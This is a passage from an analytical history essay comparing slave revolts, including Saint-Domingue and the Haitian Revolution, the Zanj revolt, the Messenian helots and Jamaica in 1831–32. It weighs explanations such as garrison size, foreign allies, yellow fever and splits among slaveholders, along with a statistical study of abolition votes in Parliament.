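Jamaica's regulars alone came close to the looser standard in 1791 and passed it by 1793, while Saint-Domingue's fell far short. With its militia included, Jamaica was well above even Quinlivan's figure. Saint-Domingue also had a militia, but its white and free coloured members were about to fight each other.

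Berbice shows how rough the comparison is. The Dutch had almost exactly the recommended number of soldiers per thousand people but could do little more than hold one plantation. The rule is about keeping order across a country, and by April 1763 order in Berbice had already collapsed. A hundred soldiers are also too few to divide among plantations along two rivers, whatever the ratio.

Garrisons could also be weaker than their official numbers suggested. In his research on yellow fever, Geggus cites reports of exceptional sickness in Jamaica's garrison at the end of 1792, so some of the 3,000 men probably couldn't fight. Slaveholders also used methods that modern armies usually avoid. In *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency*, Kott and Skarin (2016) think insurgents have become more effective since the Second World War partly because Western governments are reluctant to use the brutal methods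 of earlier centuries. A planter who burned suspects alive may have needed fewer soldiers to frighten other enslaved people. Kott and Skarin add that the evidence for most theories of insurgency is anecdotal.

Another measure is the number of soldiers per rebel instead of per inhabitant. The Dupuy Institute analysed 83 conflicts since 1945 and found that governments nearly always won when they had more than ten soldiers for each insurgent. Colonial forces often won with far fewer. At Bachelor's Adventure in 1823, the rebels outnumbered the troops several times over but lost because most of them had only blades, whereas insurgents in the modern wars could get rifles.

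### When masters armed their slaves

War could also put weapons in slaves' hands. In the 1690s Jamaica had about 10,000 whites and 30,000 blacks, most of them slaves, and was at war with France. Its lieutenant-governor, William Beeston, relied partly on armed slaves, whom he called "Negroes as could be trusted" (Swingen, *War Slavery Empire*). Most English colonies had laws against arming slaves but often ignored them in emergencies.

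Arming slaves usually made a general revolt less likely while the war lasted. Recruiters took young men who might otherwise have led one, and offered some of them freedom for fighting on the masters' side. Geggus thinks this happened during the long wars of independence in Spanish America. In the American Revolutionary War, slaves could also run away to the British, whose governor in Virginia had promised freedom to those who fought for him. Many thousands escaped, but slavery survived in the places that depended on it.

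Arming slaves could become dangerous later, when the masters wanted the weapons back. In 1795 the British recruited a unit of slave soldiers called the Black Rangers on Tobago. *Rebellions, Revolts and Mutinies in the Caribbean* (Gott, 2020) reports that plantation owners had the unit disbanded in 1800 and the soldiers sold back into slavery. The next year, two former Rangers were among the leaders of a plot to rise at Christmas. They had military training but no longer had their unit or its guns. The plotters meant to set fire to the cane outside each overseer's house and kill the whites who came running. Whites heard rumours of the plan, and the garrison commander ordered extra militia patrols over the holiday.

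### What French help was worth

In February 1794 the French Republic abolished slavery in its colonies and began using emancipation as a weapon against Britain. Rebels with French backing fought the British in Guadeloupe that year, and in Grenada, St Vincent and St Lucia in 1795. Gott (2020) argues in *Slaves and 'Free Coloureds' in the French Islands of the Caribbean* that the pressures of global war broke down control of the islands and gave slaves an unprecedented opportunity. Geggus thinks war usually made slave revolts less likely unless one of the warring powers encouraged them.

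Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, because France was encouraging revolt on all of these islands. Free people as well as slaves also took part in the revolts. Free men of colour led the one in Grenada, and the Black Caribs, a free people of African and indigenous descent, led the one in St Vincent. Both groups had weapons, experience and contacts that plantation slaves lacked. Britain had also sent regular troops from Grenada to fight on St Vincent, which helped the rebels in Grenada.

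French support helped these rebels hold territory, but it didn't last. Britain sent a large expedition in 1796 and defeated the rebels in Grenada and St Vincent. The people of Guadeloupe, whom France had helped to free, kept their freedom longer because France kept the island. But in 1802 Napoleon Bonaparte sent a French army to restore slavery there.

Former slaves in power could be unreliable allies as well. In 1799 French officials planned to start a slave revolt in Jamaica from Saint-Domingue. Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who then governed Saint-Domingue, secretly told the British, who captured the French agents. He did so because he needed trade by sea and couldn't risk a British blockade. The historians Gabriel Debien and Pierre Pluchon thought the plan was hopeless and that France was cynically trying to send Toussaint's army to its death. Philippe Girard thinks it would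 probably have succeeded if Toussaint had kept quiet.

### Rome and the Zanj

When Spartacus escaped in 73 BC, Rome had one large army fighting a rebel governor in Spain and another fighting King Mithridates in Asia Minor. Before the final battle in 71 BC, a Roman army from the Balkans landed at Brundisium, the main port for ships to Greece. The war in Spain had also ended by then, and Pompey's army returned in time to kill several thousand survivors of the battle. Crassus won without either army, but their return meant the rebels could no longer hope to outlast Rome.

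The revolt of the Zanj, in what is now southern Iraq, lasted much longer. "Zanj" was an Arabic word for people from East Africa. Landowners near Basra used large gangs of slaves to clear the salt crust from marshland and make it farmable. In 869 a free man named Ali ibn Muhammad began freeing the gangs and leading them against their masters. Free peasants and Bedouin joined them, and some historians doubt that slaves were ever a majority of the rebels.

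The Abbasid caliphs, who ruled the region, could not respond effectively because their own soldiers had spent most of the previous decade killing and replacing caliphs. The Zanj sacked Basra in 871 and built a fortified capital, al-Mukhtara, among the canals, where cavalry was of little use. Al-Muwaffaq, the caliph's brother and the real ruler, fought them without success. He then had to face a more urgent threat from Yaqub, a warlord from eastern Iran, who marched on Baghdad in 876. Al-Muwaffaq defeated Yaqub, but while his troops were busy the Zanj expanded north and took Wasit.

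Ali offered Yaqub an alliance against the caliph, but Yaqub refused, so the Zanj benefited from his war without gaining an ally. Once the danger from the east had passed, al-Muwaffaq could concentrate his army and a fleet of river boats against the Zanj. From 879 he drove them back to al-Mukhtara, then besieged it for more than two years. He offered pardons and rewards to deserters, and displayed those who accepted in front of the walls. The city fell in 883, and Ali died there.

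The Zanj had held territory for about fourteen years, much longer than most slave rebels did. Some historians think landowners never again used slave gangs on that scale in the marshes, so the revolt may have had a lasting effect. But the Zanj state depended on its enemy being busy elsewhere.

### How the Messenians got a state

The helots of Messenia gained their freedom much later, but they kept it. Sparta had conquered their land by the seventh century BC. During the revolt of the 460s, Sparta asked other Greek cities for help against the rebels on Mount Ithome. Athens sent troops, but the Spartans grew suspicious and sent them home. When the rebels left under a truce, the Athenians settled them at Naupactus, across the Gulf of Corinth.

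War between Athens and Sparta later gave the helots a nearby ally. In 425 BC the Athenians fortified Pylos, on the Messenian coast, and brought in Messenians from Naupactus to raid the countryside. Helots began to desert, and the Spartans feared a wider revolt. Thucydides, an Athenian general and historian, says that the Spartans once invited helots who had served well in war to claim their freedom. They picked about two thousand and secretly killed them, reasoning that the first to come forward were the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt the story. The Spartans also sent seven hundred helots to fight in northern Greece, where they could not join a revolt at home, and later freed them.

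No general revolt followed. Athens could shelter people who reached its one fort, but it never sent an army to drive the Spartans out of Messenia. After Athens lost the war in 404 BC, the helots had no outside ally.

In 371 BC the army of Thebes, another Greek city, defeated Sparta at Leuctra. Xenophon says that about four hundred of the seven hundred Spartan citizens there died. Sparta had about a thousand citizens left, down from perhaps eight thousand a century earlier. In the winter of 370–369 BC the Theban general Epaminondas invaded Spartan territory with a large allied army. The Spartans promised freedom to any helot who would help defend the city, and more than six thousand volunteered, so many that the Spartans were frightened of them. Other helots joined the invaders.

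Epaminondas didn't capture Sparta, but he marched into Messenia, declared it independent and founded a walled city, Messene, on the slopes of Mount Ithome. Messenian exiles returned to live there alongside freed helots. They now had a state, the highest grade of success, but they owed it more to a foreign army than to their own revolt. Many helots in Laconia, the region around Sparta, remained in bondage.

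The Spartans refused for decades to recognise Messene, but they never reconquered it. Epaminondas had reason to make Messenia's freedom last, because it deprived Sparta of much of the land and labour that supported its army. Sparta had also lost too many citizens to come back with a bigger force as Rome and al-Muwaffaq did. If the Thebans had merely drawn the Spartan army away for a few years, the helots would probably have faced it again when it returned.

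## What won the Haitian Revolution?

The former slaves of Saint-Domingue also won a state, but with their own army. The French colony covered the western third of the island of Hispaniola and produced half of Europe's sugar and coffee, according to *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* (Popkin, 2014). The revolt began in August 1791 and ended with Haiti's independence in January 1804. The rebels were stuck or losing for much of that time, so we can check what had just changed whenever their position improved.

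### Slaves, whites and free people of colour

The last colonial census, which closed in August 1789, understated the population, partly because planters under-reported their slaves. Geggus (2024), in *Kongomania and the Haitian Revolution*, compares its figures with his own estimate for the eve of the revolt.

| Group | Census of 1789 | Estimate for mid-1791 |
|---|---|---|
| Slaves | 434,429 | 510,000 to 520,000 |
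| Whites | 30,831 | 35,000 |
| Free people of colour | 24,848 | 32,000 |

On either count there were fourteen or fifteen slaves for every white person, about the same as in Berbice. But there were fewer than eight slaves for every free person, because there were nearly as many free people of African or mixed descent as whites. This group owned about a third of the slaves and made up most of the militia that policed them. Some had also fought in a war. The Museum of the American Revolution's *Brothers in Liberty* describes a regiment of free men of colour who attacked the British fortifications at Savannah, Georgia, in 1779. Several of them later helped lead the fight for Haitian independence.

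The whites therefore depended on a group that they denied political rights. When revolution began in France in 1789, the planters demanded to run the colony themselves, and threatened to declare independence or turn to Britain if the National Assembly in Paris interfered with slavery. The Assembly promised to change nothing without the colonial whites' consent. Spokesmen for the free people of colour offered to ally with the whites against the slaves, but most whites thought that any concession on race would eventually bring down slavery.

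In October 1790 Vincent Ogé, a free man of colour, returned from France and led a small rising for equal rights. He didn't ask the slaves to join, and white troops quickly defeated him. The colonists executed Ogé and his followers so cruelly that the Assembly took offence and gave political rights to a minority of free men of colour. By the summer of 1791 the colonial whites were at odds with both Paris and their own militia.

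### The rising of August 1791

The slaves who planned the revolt were mostly drivers, who directed the work gangs on the plantations. Thornton (2024), in *Kongomania and the Numbers Game*, mentions an allegation that some 200 of them met to prepare it. Drivers were used to giving orders, and each had a workforce he could lead into the revolt. A few days before the rising, some slaves set fire to an estate building too early and revealed the plot under questioning, but the authorities failed to stop the revolt. The leak did less harm than the one that ruined Gabriel's plan in Virginia, perhaps because the rebels could begin on their own estates instead of gathering in one place.

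On the night of 22–23 August, slaves on the northern plain began killing their masters and burning the plantations. Geggus gives the details in *Kongomania Redux, The Haitian Revolution* (2024), a reply to his critics. At first the rising covered only the lowlands between the parishes of Limonade and Limbé, and the eastern half of the plain joined slowly over the following year. Free people of colour in the west of the colony started a separate rebellion at about the same time. The regular troops were few and inexperienced. Of the 962 men in the regiment at Cap Français, the main northern city, only 235 had been in combat.

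Even so, the rebels could not take the major cities, and the whites could not retake the countryside. In December 1791 the rebel leaders offered peace in exchange for freedom for themselves and their families. Their followers would go back to forced labour under better conditions. One proposal would have given slaves three days a week to work for themselves. At one point the main leader, Jean-François, was asking for the freedom of only fifty people. The leaders kept the talks secret from their followers for as long as they could. Geggus thinks that the rebels had started with much higher ambitions and that the stalemate forced them to settle for less. The whites rejected the offer anyway, because they expected an army from France.

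In April 1792 France gave all free men of colour the same political rights as whites, which gave many of them a reason to fight for the government. It also sent more soldiers. Slaves were still a huge majority, but by the autumn, according to Popkin, French troops had regained control of most of the colony.

### How France came to free the slaves

News then arrived that revolutionaries in Paris had overthrown the king in August 1792. The new government's commissioners, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, were already in the colony with orders to enforce the rights of free men of colour, and most whites refused to obey the commissioners. Early in 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain. Spain, which ruled the eastern part of Hispaniola, recruited Jean-François and most of the other rebel leaders to fight the French. The rebels had been close to defeat a few months earlier,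 but they now had an ally across the border who could supply them with weapons.

In June 1793 white opponents of the French commissioners, Sonthonax and Polverel, tried to seize Cap Français. The commissioners had too few troops to stop them, so they offered freedom to rebel slaves who would fight for the Republic. Thousands of rebels entered the city and the commissioners' enemies fled, though much of Cap Français burned down. On 29 August Sonthonax declared all slaves in the northern province free, and by the end of October the commissioners had extended emancipation to the whole colony.

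The revolt gave the commissioners a reason to offer the slaves freedom, since they would not have needed to bargain with people who were still working on the plantations. But slaves had been in revolt for almost two years before any French official offered them general freedom, and the commissioners did so when other whites were about to overthrow the commissioners themselves.

Some planters invited the British, who landed in September 1793 and occupied part of the colony. The National Convention in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies on 4 February 1794, partly out of idealism but also because France badly needed black soldiers to keep Saint-Domingue. The law mattered most where France needed former slaves to defend its territory. It never took effect in France's Indian Ocean colonies. Popkin points out that the British were not threatening them, and Girard (2011), in *Napoléon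 voulait-il rétablir l'esclavage en Haïti ?*, adds that the planters there refused to apply it.

### Toussaint changes sides

Most rebel generals stayed with Spain even after they heard about the law, but Toussaint Louverture did not. He was born a slave but was free well before the revolution, and had once owned a small plantation and a few slaves. By 1794 he had what Popkin considers the best-organised and most effective force on the island. In May he took that force to the French side, and by that summer the French had regained the upper hand. Spain made peace in 1795 and gave up its claim to the eastern part of the island.

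The British stayed until 1798. Geggus writes in *The British Army and the Slave Revolt* that they sent more than 20,000 soldiers. He puts both British and French losses in Saint-Domingue at roughly 60 to 85 percent of the men sent, and even the lower figure would mean Britain lost more than 12,000. Combat caused less than 5 percent of the British losses, and disease caused nearly all the rest. Toussaint negotiated the British withdrawal in secret and increasingly ignored the officials France sent to supervise him.

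Toussaint then defeated André Rigaud, the leader of the free people of colour in the south, in a bloody civil war. By 1801 he controlled the whole island and had issued a constitution that made him governor for life. But his rule was unpopular with many of the people he had helped to free. He needed plantation exports to pay his army, so he cut former slaves' wages and made them stay on one plantation for life. Dessalines, his leading general, severely punished those who resisted. According to Girard, plantation workers near Cap Français revolted in November 1801 and Toussaint violently put them down. French troops landed three months later.

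### Leclerc's expedition

In October 1801 Britain and France agreed preliminary terms of peace. The British navy had kept large French fleets out of the Caribbean for years, and Napoleon Bonaparte, who now ruled France, immediately used the peace to send his brother-in-law, Charles Victoire Leclerc, with an army against Toussaint. Girard, in his work on the French navy, counts 32 ships of the line and 22 frigates at Saint-Domingue in the spring of 1802, two-thirds of the French fleet. The first phase of the expedition brought 24,500 soldiers and 4,500 sailors, according to *El virus mortífero* (Murgueitio Manrique, 2025). Toussaint had about 16,000 troops.

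Leclerc promised that nobody would lose their freedom. Many black soldiers and workers believed him, or disliked Toussaint enough to stay neutral. The general in charge of the south joined the French at once, and so did Toussaint's brother Paul. After three months of hard fighting, Toussaint and his remaining generals gave up. They kept their ranks, and most rejoined the French army. In June Leclerc arrested Toussaint and shipped him to France, where he died in prison in April 1803.

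Yellow fever had broken out in late April. By the summer, Murgueitio Manrique writes, Leclerc had about 3,000 fit European soldiers and another 7,000 sick or wounded. He therefore depended heavily on black troops, whose loyalty rested on his promise. In June he began confiscating guns from the rural population. Sonthonax and Toussaint had both told former slaves that only their weapons guaranteed their freedom, so many people concluded that slavery was coming back. Leclerc tried to reassure them. When a planter tore the epaulettes off an officer who had been a slave and ordered him back to the fields, Leclerc put the planter in the pillory with a sign calling him a supporter of slavery.

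Then people learned that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe. Historians usually say that Bonaparte had intended the same for Saint-Domingue from the beginning. Girard argues that he was more pragmatic. Bonaparte's secret instructions to Leclerc ruled out re-enslaving free people, and he knew that restoring slavery there would be difficult because the black population was so large and well armed. But he also wrote a private letter about partly restoring slavery in Saint-Domingue. Former slaves could not know his intentions, but they knew what had happened in Guadeloupe, where the French government had also resolved that everyone would remain free. They now had little reason to trust its promises.

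African-born leaders such as Sans-Souci and Macaya had returned to war in July, while Dessalines and Henri Christophe, another of Toussaint's generals, were still hunting rebels for the French. In August black regiments deserted in large numbers. In October Dessalines and Christophe changed sides, as did Alexandre Pétion, an officer of colour who had fought against Toussaint and come back with Leclerc. Most of the people divided by Toussaint's civil war were now fighting the same enemy.

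Leclerc died of yellow fever at the start of November. His successor, Donatien de Rochambeau, was so brutal that he helped unite the black and coloured armies, according to Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti. The alliance still quarrelled violently, and Christophe had Sans-Souci killed in 1803. Britain and France went back to war that May, and British ships cut off French supplies and reinforcements. Dessalines defeated Rochambeau outside Cap Français on 18 November. The French agreed to leave, and Dessalines declared independence six weeks later. In the following months he had thousands of the remaining whites killed. Slavery never returned, but Haiti's new rulers still forced many people to work on plantations.

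### Did the rebels win because there were so many of them?

The slaves' majority explains why their revolt was hard to crush, but not when they won. They had about the same numerical advantage in August 1791, when they couldn't take the cities, and in the autumn of 1792, when they were losing. By 1803 the black population was probably smaller, because the slave trade had stopped and war had killed many people. But the rebels' allies had changed. The rebels lost ground after France won over free men of colour, recovered when Spain armed them and the French commissioners freed them, and beat France after black and coloured officers left Leclerc.

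A large population still mattered. Rebels in Guadeloupe also fought hard in 1802, but the island had far fewer people. They had no large reserve of fighters or territory to fall back on, and they lost.

### African soldiers and creole generals

Thornton thinks historians have overlooked the military experience that slaves brought from Africa. Soldiers in Kongo and Dahomey, two African kingdoms often at war, usually fought in small groups. They advanced from cover, fired until the enemy's return fire grew heavy, ran, and gathered again for another attack. This took practice, because everyone had to know when to run and where to meet, though European officers thought it disorderly. Thornton argues that Toussaint and Dessalines beat the French by combining small groups that fought this way with regiments trained in the European style.

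Geggus doubts that the slaves' military experience in Africa was so important. He compiled records of 31,382 slaves on 352 plantations and estimates that just over half of the colony's slaves came from Africa. About 35 percent of all slaves came from the war-torn societies that he considers most relevant to Thornton's case. Nobody knows how many of them had been soldiers, and he notes that armies may have captured more porters than fighters. He also thinks the rebels' tactics came naturally to people with few weapons and many fighters. In *Defenders of Liberty*, Mobley objects to his relying on exact proportions to judge the contribution of the "Congos", the colonists' name for people from west-central Africa.

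Geggus's percentages don't settle the question, because veterans can matter far more than their share of the population suggests, as Spartacus's gladiators did. Timing is a bigger problem for Thornton's argument, since most of the African veterans were already in the colony in 1791 and 1792, when the rebels did not win. In 1802 Toussaint's army had both kinds of unit, and it still surrendered within three months. African experience probably helped rebels survive in the hills until circumstances improved. By then a decade of war had also trained thousands of people who had never been soldiers in Africa.

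Jordan, in The New York Review of Books, suggested that creoles, who supplied most of the leaders in Saint-Domingue, were more likely than Africans to know how to use firearms. Toussaint also had great political skill, and Popkin thinks his success relied heavily on playing the European powers against one another. But he could do that only while they were fighting over the colony. In early 1802 he was still in command but had no foreign ally against France, and he lost. The final victory came while he was in prison or dead, although the generals who won it had learned to command in his army.

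### How much did yellow fever decide?

Murgueitio Manrique argues that yellow fever was the main cause of the French defeat and that historians wrongly treat it as a side issue. The death counts strongly support him. Leclerc and Roussier's *Lettres du Général Leclerc* (1937), an edition of the general's letters, reports that 35,000 men arrived under his command. More than 21,000 died of disease and about 7,000 in combat, which would have left about 7,000 alive. With the same combat losses but no deaths from disease, Leclerc would have had about 28,000.

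The same edition reprints estimates by Pamphile de Lacroix, a French general who served in the expedition. The estimates cover Leclerc's time in command and leave out French officers and sailors.

| Group | Killed in war | Died of disease or exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| French soldiers | 5,000 | 20,651 |
| Black people and people of colour | 7,000 | 2,000 |

Lacroix added another 4,000 black and coloured people whom the French drowned or killed under cover of law. He could know much more about his own army's deaths than the rebels', so the second row is rough. But the contrast is plausible, because people who had lived with mosquito-borne yellow fever for years were often immune, while soldiers fresh from Europe were not.

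Disease alone did not defeat an empire, though. Yellow fever also struck the French in Guadeloupe in 1802 and killed their commander, but they kept the island and restored slavery. In Saint-Domingue, the disease killed thousands of British soldiers, but those deaths did not free any slaves, and Toussaint's army still had to take over the territory that the British left.

The fever was decisive in 1802 because France was trying to hold a large, armed population. Each European death made Leclerc more dependent on black soldiers, just as those soldiers were losing faith in him. The rebels knew that European troops died in the summer. Geggus reports that most historians think Toussaint's generals surrendered only to wait for disease to weaken the French. If so, the rebels were using the fever deliberately, but it is hard to be sure because the generals spent months fighting other rebels for the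 French.

### Why did a more united France still lose?

Division among the masters does not easily explain the last two years of the war. French officials and colonists had fought each other in Cap Français in 1793, but in 1802 France had one government, a large army and peace with Britain, and it still lost. The renewed war with Britain explains only the end of the campaign, because the French position had collapsed by the autumn of 1802, about seven months before that war began.

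I think it stretches the idea of a ruling elite too far to include the black generals, even though they had army ranks and large estates. Including them would save the explanation, since their desertion would then be another split among the rulers. But many of these men had been slaves, and they left because France seemed likely to bring slavery back. If rebels count as rulers whenever they have gained some power, almost any successful revolt will appear to confirm the theory.

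The former slaves could keep what they had gained from the divisions among the French in 1793 even after those divisions ended. Before 1793, France was trying to put rebels back to work on plantations that its own colonists still controlled or hoped to recover. By 1802, the former slaves had been free for more than eight years and had guns, experienced officers and a government of their own. France now had to conquer a country, and it needed many more soldiers than it had needed to contain the revolt of 1791.

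Bonaparte might still have avoided the disaster. Toussaint's generals had accepted French rule in the spring of 1802 in return for a promise of freedom, and several of them fought for France until October. If Bonaparte had kept the same promise in Guadeloupe and let people in Saint-Domingue keep their guns, he might have governed Saint-Domingue through those generals for years.

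## Did division among the masters decide the outcome?

In 1793, French officials in Saint-Domingue offered freedom to rebel slaves because other whites were about to overthrow the officials. Many political scientists would expect something like this, because they think regimes rarely fall while their rulers are united, however much the people below hate them.

### Why a split at the top might matter

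The sociologist Theda Skocpol compared the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). She concluded that the state's administration and army had to break down before a social revolution could happen, and that revolutionaries did not cause the breakdown. Each state faced stronger foreign armies, but its landholding system and political institutions limited how its rulers could respond. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the privileged classes helped bring down the monarchy through short-sightedness, and its fall left them defenceless against the peasants. Skocpol admitted that Russia fits this pattern poorly. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, its king made reforms with the partial consent of the ruling classes, and no revolution followed.

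Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter made a similar claim about modern dictatorships in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986). They argued that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime between hard-liners, who want to keep ruling by force, and soft-liners, who may have been just as willing to use repression at first. In a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, they say that soft-liners change when they realise the regime will soon need some kind of election to justify itself.

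Divided rulers can help rebels by failing to repress them, as in 1250, when Turanshah's other troops did not defend him against the Bahriyya.

One faction may instead look for allies outside the ruling group. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski treated this step as the first critical threshold on the way to democracy. He added that popular mobilisation often follows and spreads well beyond the allies the faction chose. A faction that needed soldiers usually helped slaves more than an officer who refused to shoot, because it could give them guns and a legal promise of freedom.

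### Did the split cause the revolt, or the revolt the split?

O'Donnell and Schmitter had few cases to work from. Schmitter recalls in *Reflections on ‘Transitology’* that they were watching Southern Europe and Latin America in the early 1980s and did not imagine that almost seventy other countries would soon follow. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, found that their rule fitted Latin America well but failed for most transitions in Africa and after the Soviet collapse. She cites Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle's study of 42 African countries, in which change more often came from below and rulers resisted it as long as they could. In several African and East European countries, popular protest was the main reason rulers agreed to negotiate.

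A slave revolt can divide rulers in the same way. It kills people and costs money, and people who disagreed mildly about slavery may disagree sharply about who should pay to defend it. So even if rulers were divided wherever rebels won something, the division may have resulted from the revolt's strength rather than caused its success.

Dates help to show whether a split was a cause or a result of a revolt, since a quarrel that began before the revolt can't have been its result. But rulers nearly always disagree about something, so anyone who looks back from a successful revolt for an earlier split will probably find one. The words "direct or indirect" in O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim make it even harder to disprove.

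Some ruling groups also split more easily than others. Geddes argues that military governments tend to break up from within, while rival factions in a ruling party have stronger reasons to cooperate, and she found preliminary support for this in data on 163 authoritarian regimes. Colonial slaveholders were more like a ruling party. They all stood to lose property if slavery ended, so they rarely disagreed about whether to put down a revolt. A split was more likely between the colony and the government at home, whose ministers could give up slavery and stay in office.

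### Jamaica, 1831–32

Jamaica's planters had been quarrelling with the British government for years before Samuel Sharpe organised his strike. The government proposed reforms to slavery in 1823, and the planters resisted them. In April 1831 abolitionists began a campaign in the House of Commons for immediate emancipation. Reckord (1968), in *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831*, describes how white Jamaicans responded with public meetings across the island from July to November. Speakers called for armed revolt and discussed getting help from the United States, and newspapers printed what they said. In November the island's Assembly almost unanimously refused even to discuss a ban on flogging women.

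Slaves heard about much of this. Baptist church members told the missionary William Knibb that overseers taunted them about their coming freedom while flogging them. In June the Colonial Office sent governors a royal proclamation to calm the unrest it expected, but Jamaica's governor did not publish it until December. The split among the masters therefore came before the revolt and helped start it.

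Division among the masters didn't help the rebels once the fighting began. The rebels' main military unit, the Black Regiment, had about 150 men and 50 guns. On 28 December it drove the militia back to Montego Bay, and the rebels briefly held the surrounding country. But the army and the militia both fought them, and no white faction tried to recruit them. The planters who had talked of defying Britain now relied on British troops, who ended most of the armed resistance by the first week of January.

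The strikers were just as exposed, because those on one estate could not count on support from hundreds of others. At Georgia estate the militia attacked the slaves' village at daybreak with a field gun, dragged people out one by one and shot a man as an example. Sir Willoughby Cotton, who commanded the army, offered pardons to people who went back to work, but militiamen, many of them overseers and estate managers, sometimes shot people he had pardoned. The masters agreed that the revolt had to end, though they disagreed about how much revenge to take.

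Officials counted 207 slaves killed in the rebellion, a figure that Reckord doubts. The courts tried 626 people and executed 312. Property losses came to more than £1.1 million in Jamaican currency.

The planters then widened the split. They blamed the missionaries for the revolt, put some of them on trial and destroyed their chapels. The missionaries had taught slaves to obey, but the Baptists and Wesleyans now concluded that they could work in Jamaica only if slavery ended. They sent delegates to England, who spoke at public meetings and warned parliamentary committees that delaying abolition would bring another revolt. Reckord writes that nobody had yet established how much this warning influenced the government as a whole. It did persuade Lord Howick, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, whose plan for complete abolition went to the cabinet in January 1833.

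Other pressures were building at the same time. The Reform Act of 1832 changed which towns had seats in Parliament, and the election that followed brought in new members. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the *American Historical Review*, emphasises the complaints that slaves across the empire brought to colonial magistrates. Officials and abolitionists in London used the case files as evidence against slavery. The sequence of events in Jamaica makes it likely that the revolt mattered, but can't show how much.

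### Did revolts change votes in Parliament?

Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, tried to measure the effect. Many slave owners lived in Britain and treated their slaves as a distant investment. A revolt destroyed property and raised the cost of defence, making the investment worth less. Leon-Ablan argues that some owners then preferred to give up their slaves for compensation, and pressed their local MPs to support abolition on those terms.

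Parliament eventually paid owners £20 million, about 5 percent of Britain's annual output, and the claims they filed show where they lived and where they owned slaves. Leon-Ablan used the claims to study 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales. For each one, he counted the residents who owned slaves in a colony that had a revolt of at least 1,000 people between 1823 and 1832. He then looked at seven votes from June and July 1833 for which lists of the losing side survive. The abolitionists lost all seven, so a constituency counts as supporting abolition if one of its MPs appears on any of the lists.

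In simplified form, he estimated

support = α + β × ln(owners affected) + controls + error,

where β measures how much support rose with exposure to revolts. The controls include the total number of owners, changes in sugar exports, local antislavery petitions and whether an MP owned slaves. He found β to be about 0.137, so doubling the number of affected owners went with a rise of roughly nine percentage points in the chance of support.

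He multiplied β by the average logarithm of affected owners and by the 192 constituencies to get a total of 42.5 votes for abolition. Using the median instead gives 37. Since 89 constituencies supported abolition on this measure, revolts would account for two-fifths or more of them. But the standard error of β is 0.062, so a 95 percent confidence interval around the higher total runs from about 5 to 80 votes.

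These figures measure the effect of revolts only if people who owned slaves in rebellious colonies didn't happen to live in places that already favoured abolition. Leon-Ablan found that more exposed constituencies were no more likely to have a candidate who had pledged to support abolition, or to elect one. The relationship also held when he compared people who owned slaves in the four Jamaican parishes where the 1831 revolt took place with those who owned slaves elsewhere in Jamaica.

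He also used the ruggedness of each colony's land as an instrument, a variable that should affect the votes only by making revolts more likely. The estimate barely changed, but this is weak reassurance because mountainous Jamaica had by far the most slaves, and rugged land could have affected owners' profits in other ways.

A more serious problem is that the seven recorded votes concerned only the terms of the abolition bill. The bill itself passed its second reading unopposed, so nobody recorded who supported it. One of the seven votes was on a proposal to cut the owners' compensation from £20 million to £15 million, and Leon-Ablan counts a vote for the cut as a vote for abolition. But owners who hoped for a buyout would have wanted their MPs to vote against it. The pattern might instead mean that MPs in these places were more hostile to slave owners, although the results on pledged candidates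 are evidence against that.

The comparisons between colonies are also less clear than they look. Leon-Ablan reports significant effects for owners in Jamaica and British Guiana, which had large revolts, but not for those in Barbados, Antigua or St Vincent. But the estimate for St Vincent (0.173) is larger than the one for Jamaica (0.149), only less precise. His appendix lists a revolt involving thousands of slaves in Antigua in 1831, so the lack of a clear effect there may be evidence against his theory.

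His evidence on slave prices stops in 1827, four years before Sharpe's revolt. Prices in Jamaica fell after smaller disturbances in the winter of 1823–24, but the British government had just begun to press for reforms, which could also have worried buyers.

Some owners changed sides. The Marquess of Chandos, who chaired the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist in early 1833 and claimed compensation for 379 slaves. Compensation probably made such a change much easier. Similarly, Schmitter thinks recent democracies lasted partly because the rich found their interests at least as safe as under dictatorship. British slave owners got £20 million and four more years of forced labour, called apprenticeship. The revolts may have made them more willing to accept that deal, but how many votes this changed is very uncertain.

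### The American Civil War

In the United States, the split among the rulers became a war. Abraham Lincoln won the 1860 presidential election on a promise to keep slavery out of new territories. Eleven slave states then left the Union, and fighting began in April 1861. Runaway slaves had contributed to the quarrel, since North and South had argued for years about returning them. But the census counted only about a thousand runaways a year, and no slave revolt forced the South to secede, so the split mostly preceded mass resistance by the slaves.

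At first the Union was not trying to free anyone. Several slave states had stayed loyal, and some Union commanders sent runaways back to their owners. In May 1861 three men whom the Confederates had put to work on a gun battery escaped by boat to Fort Monroe, in Virginia. Benjamin Butler, the Union general there, kept them on the grounds that the enemy had been using them for war. Hundreds more arrived within weeks. Congress backed Butler's policy that August, and in March 1862 it forbade the army to return runaways.

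Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 declared slaves free in the areas still in rebellion and opened the Union army to them. By the end of the war, perhaps half a million slaves had reached Union lines, and about 180,000 black men, most of them former slaves, had served in the army. The Confederate congress also voted to enlist slaves in March 1865, but the Confederacy surrendered within weeks.

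W. E. B. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), called the slaves' part in the American Civil War a general strike. He argued that they waited until it was clear that the Union army would not send them back, and then transferred their labour from the planters to the army. The Confederacy lost people who grew its food and dug its fortifications, while the Union gained labourers, spies and soldiers. Du Bois thought about half a million people took part directly.

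"Strike" may suggest too much organisation. Nobody called a strike or presented the slaves' demands, and some of those who left were running from the fighting. Most of the nearly four million slaves never reached Union lines during the war. But escaping didn't require much organisation. A family could walk to an army camp without joining a large plot that an informer might betray. Each group that got through safely made it easier for others to believe they could do the same.

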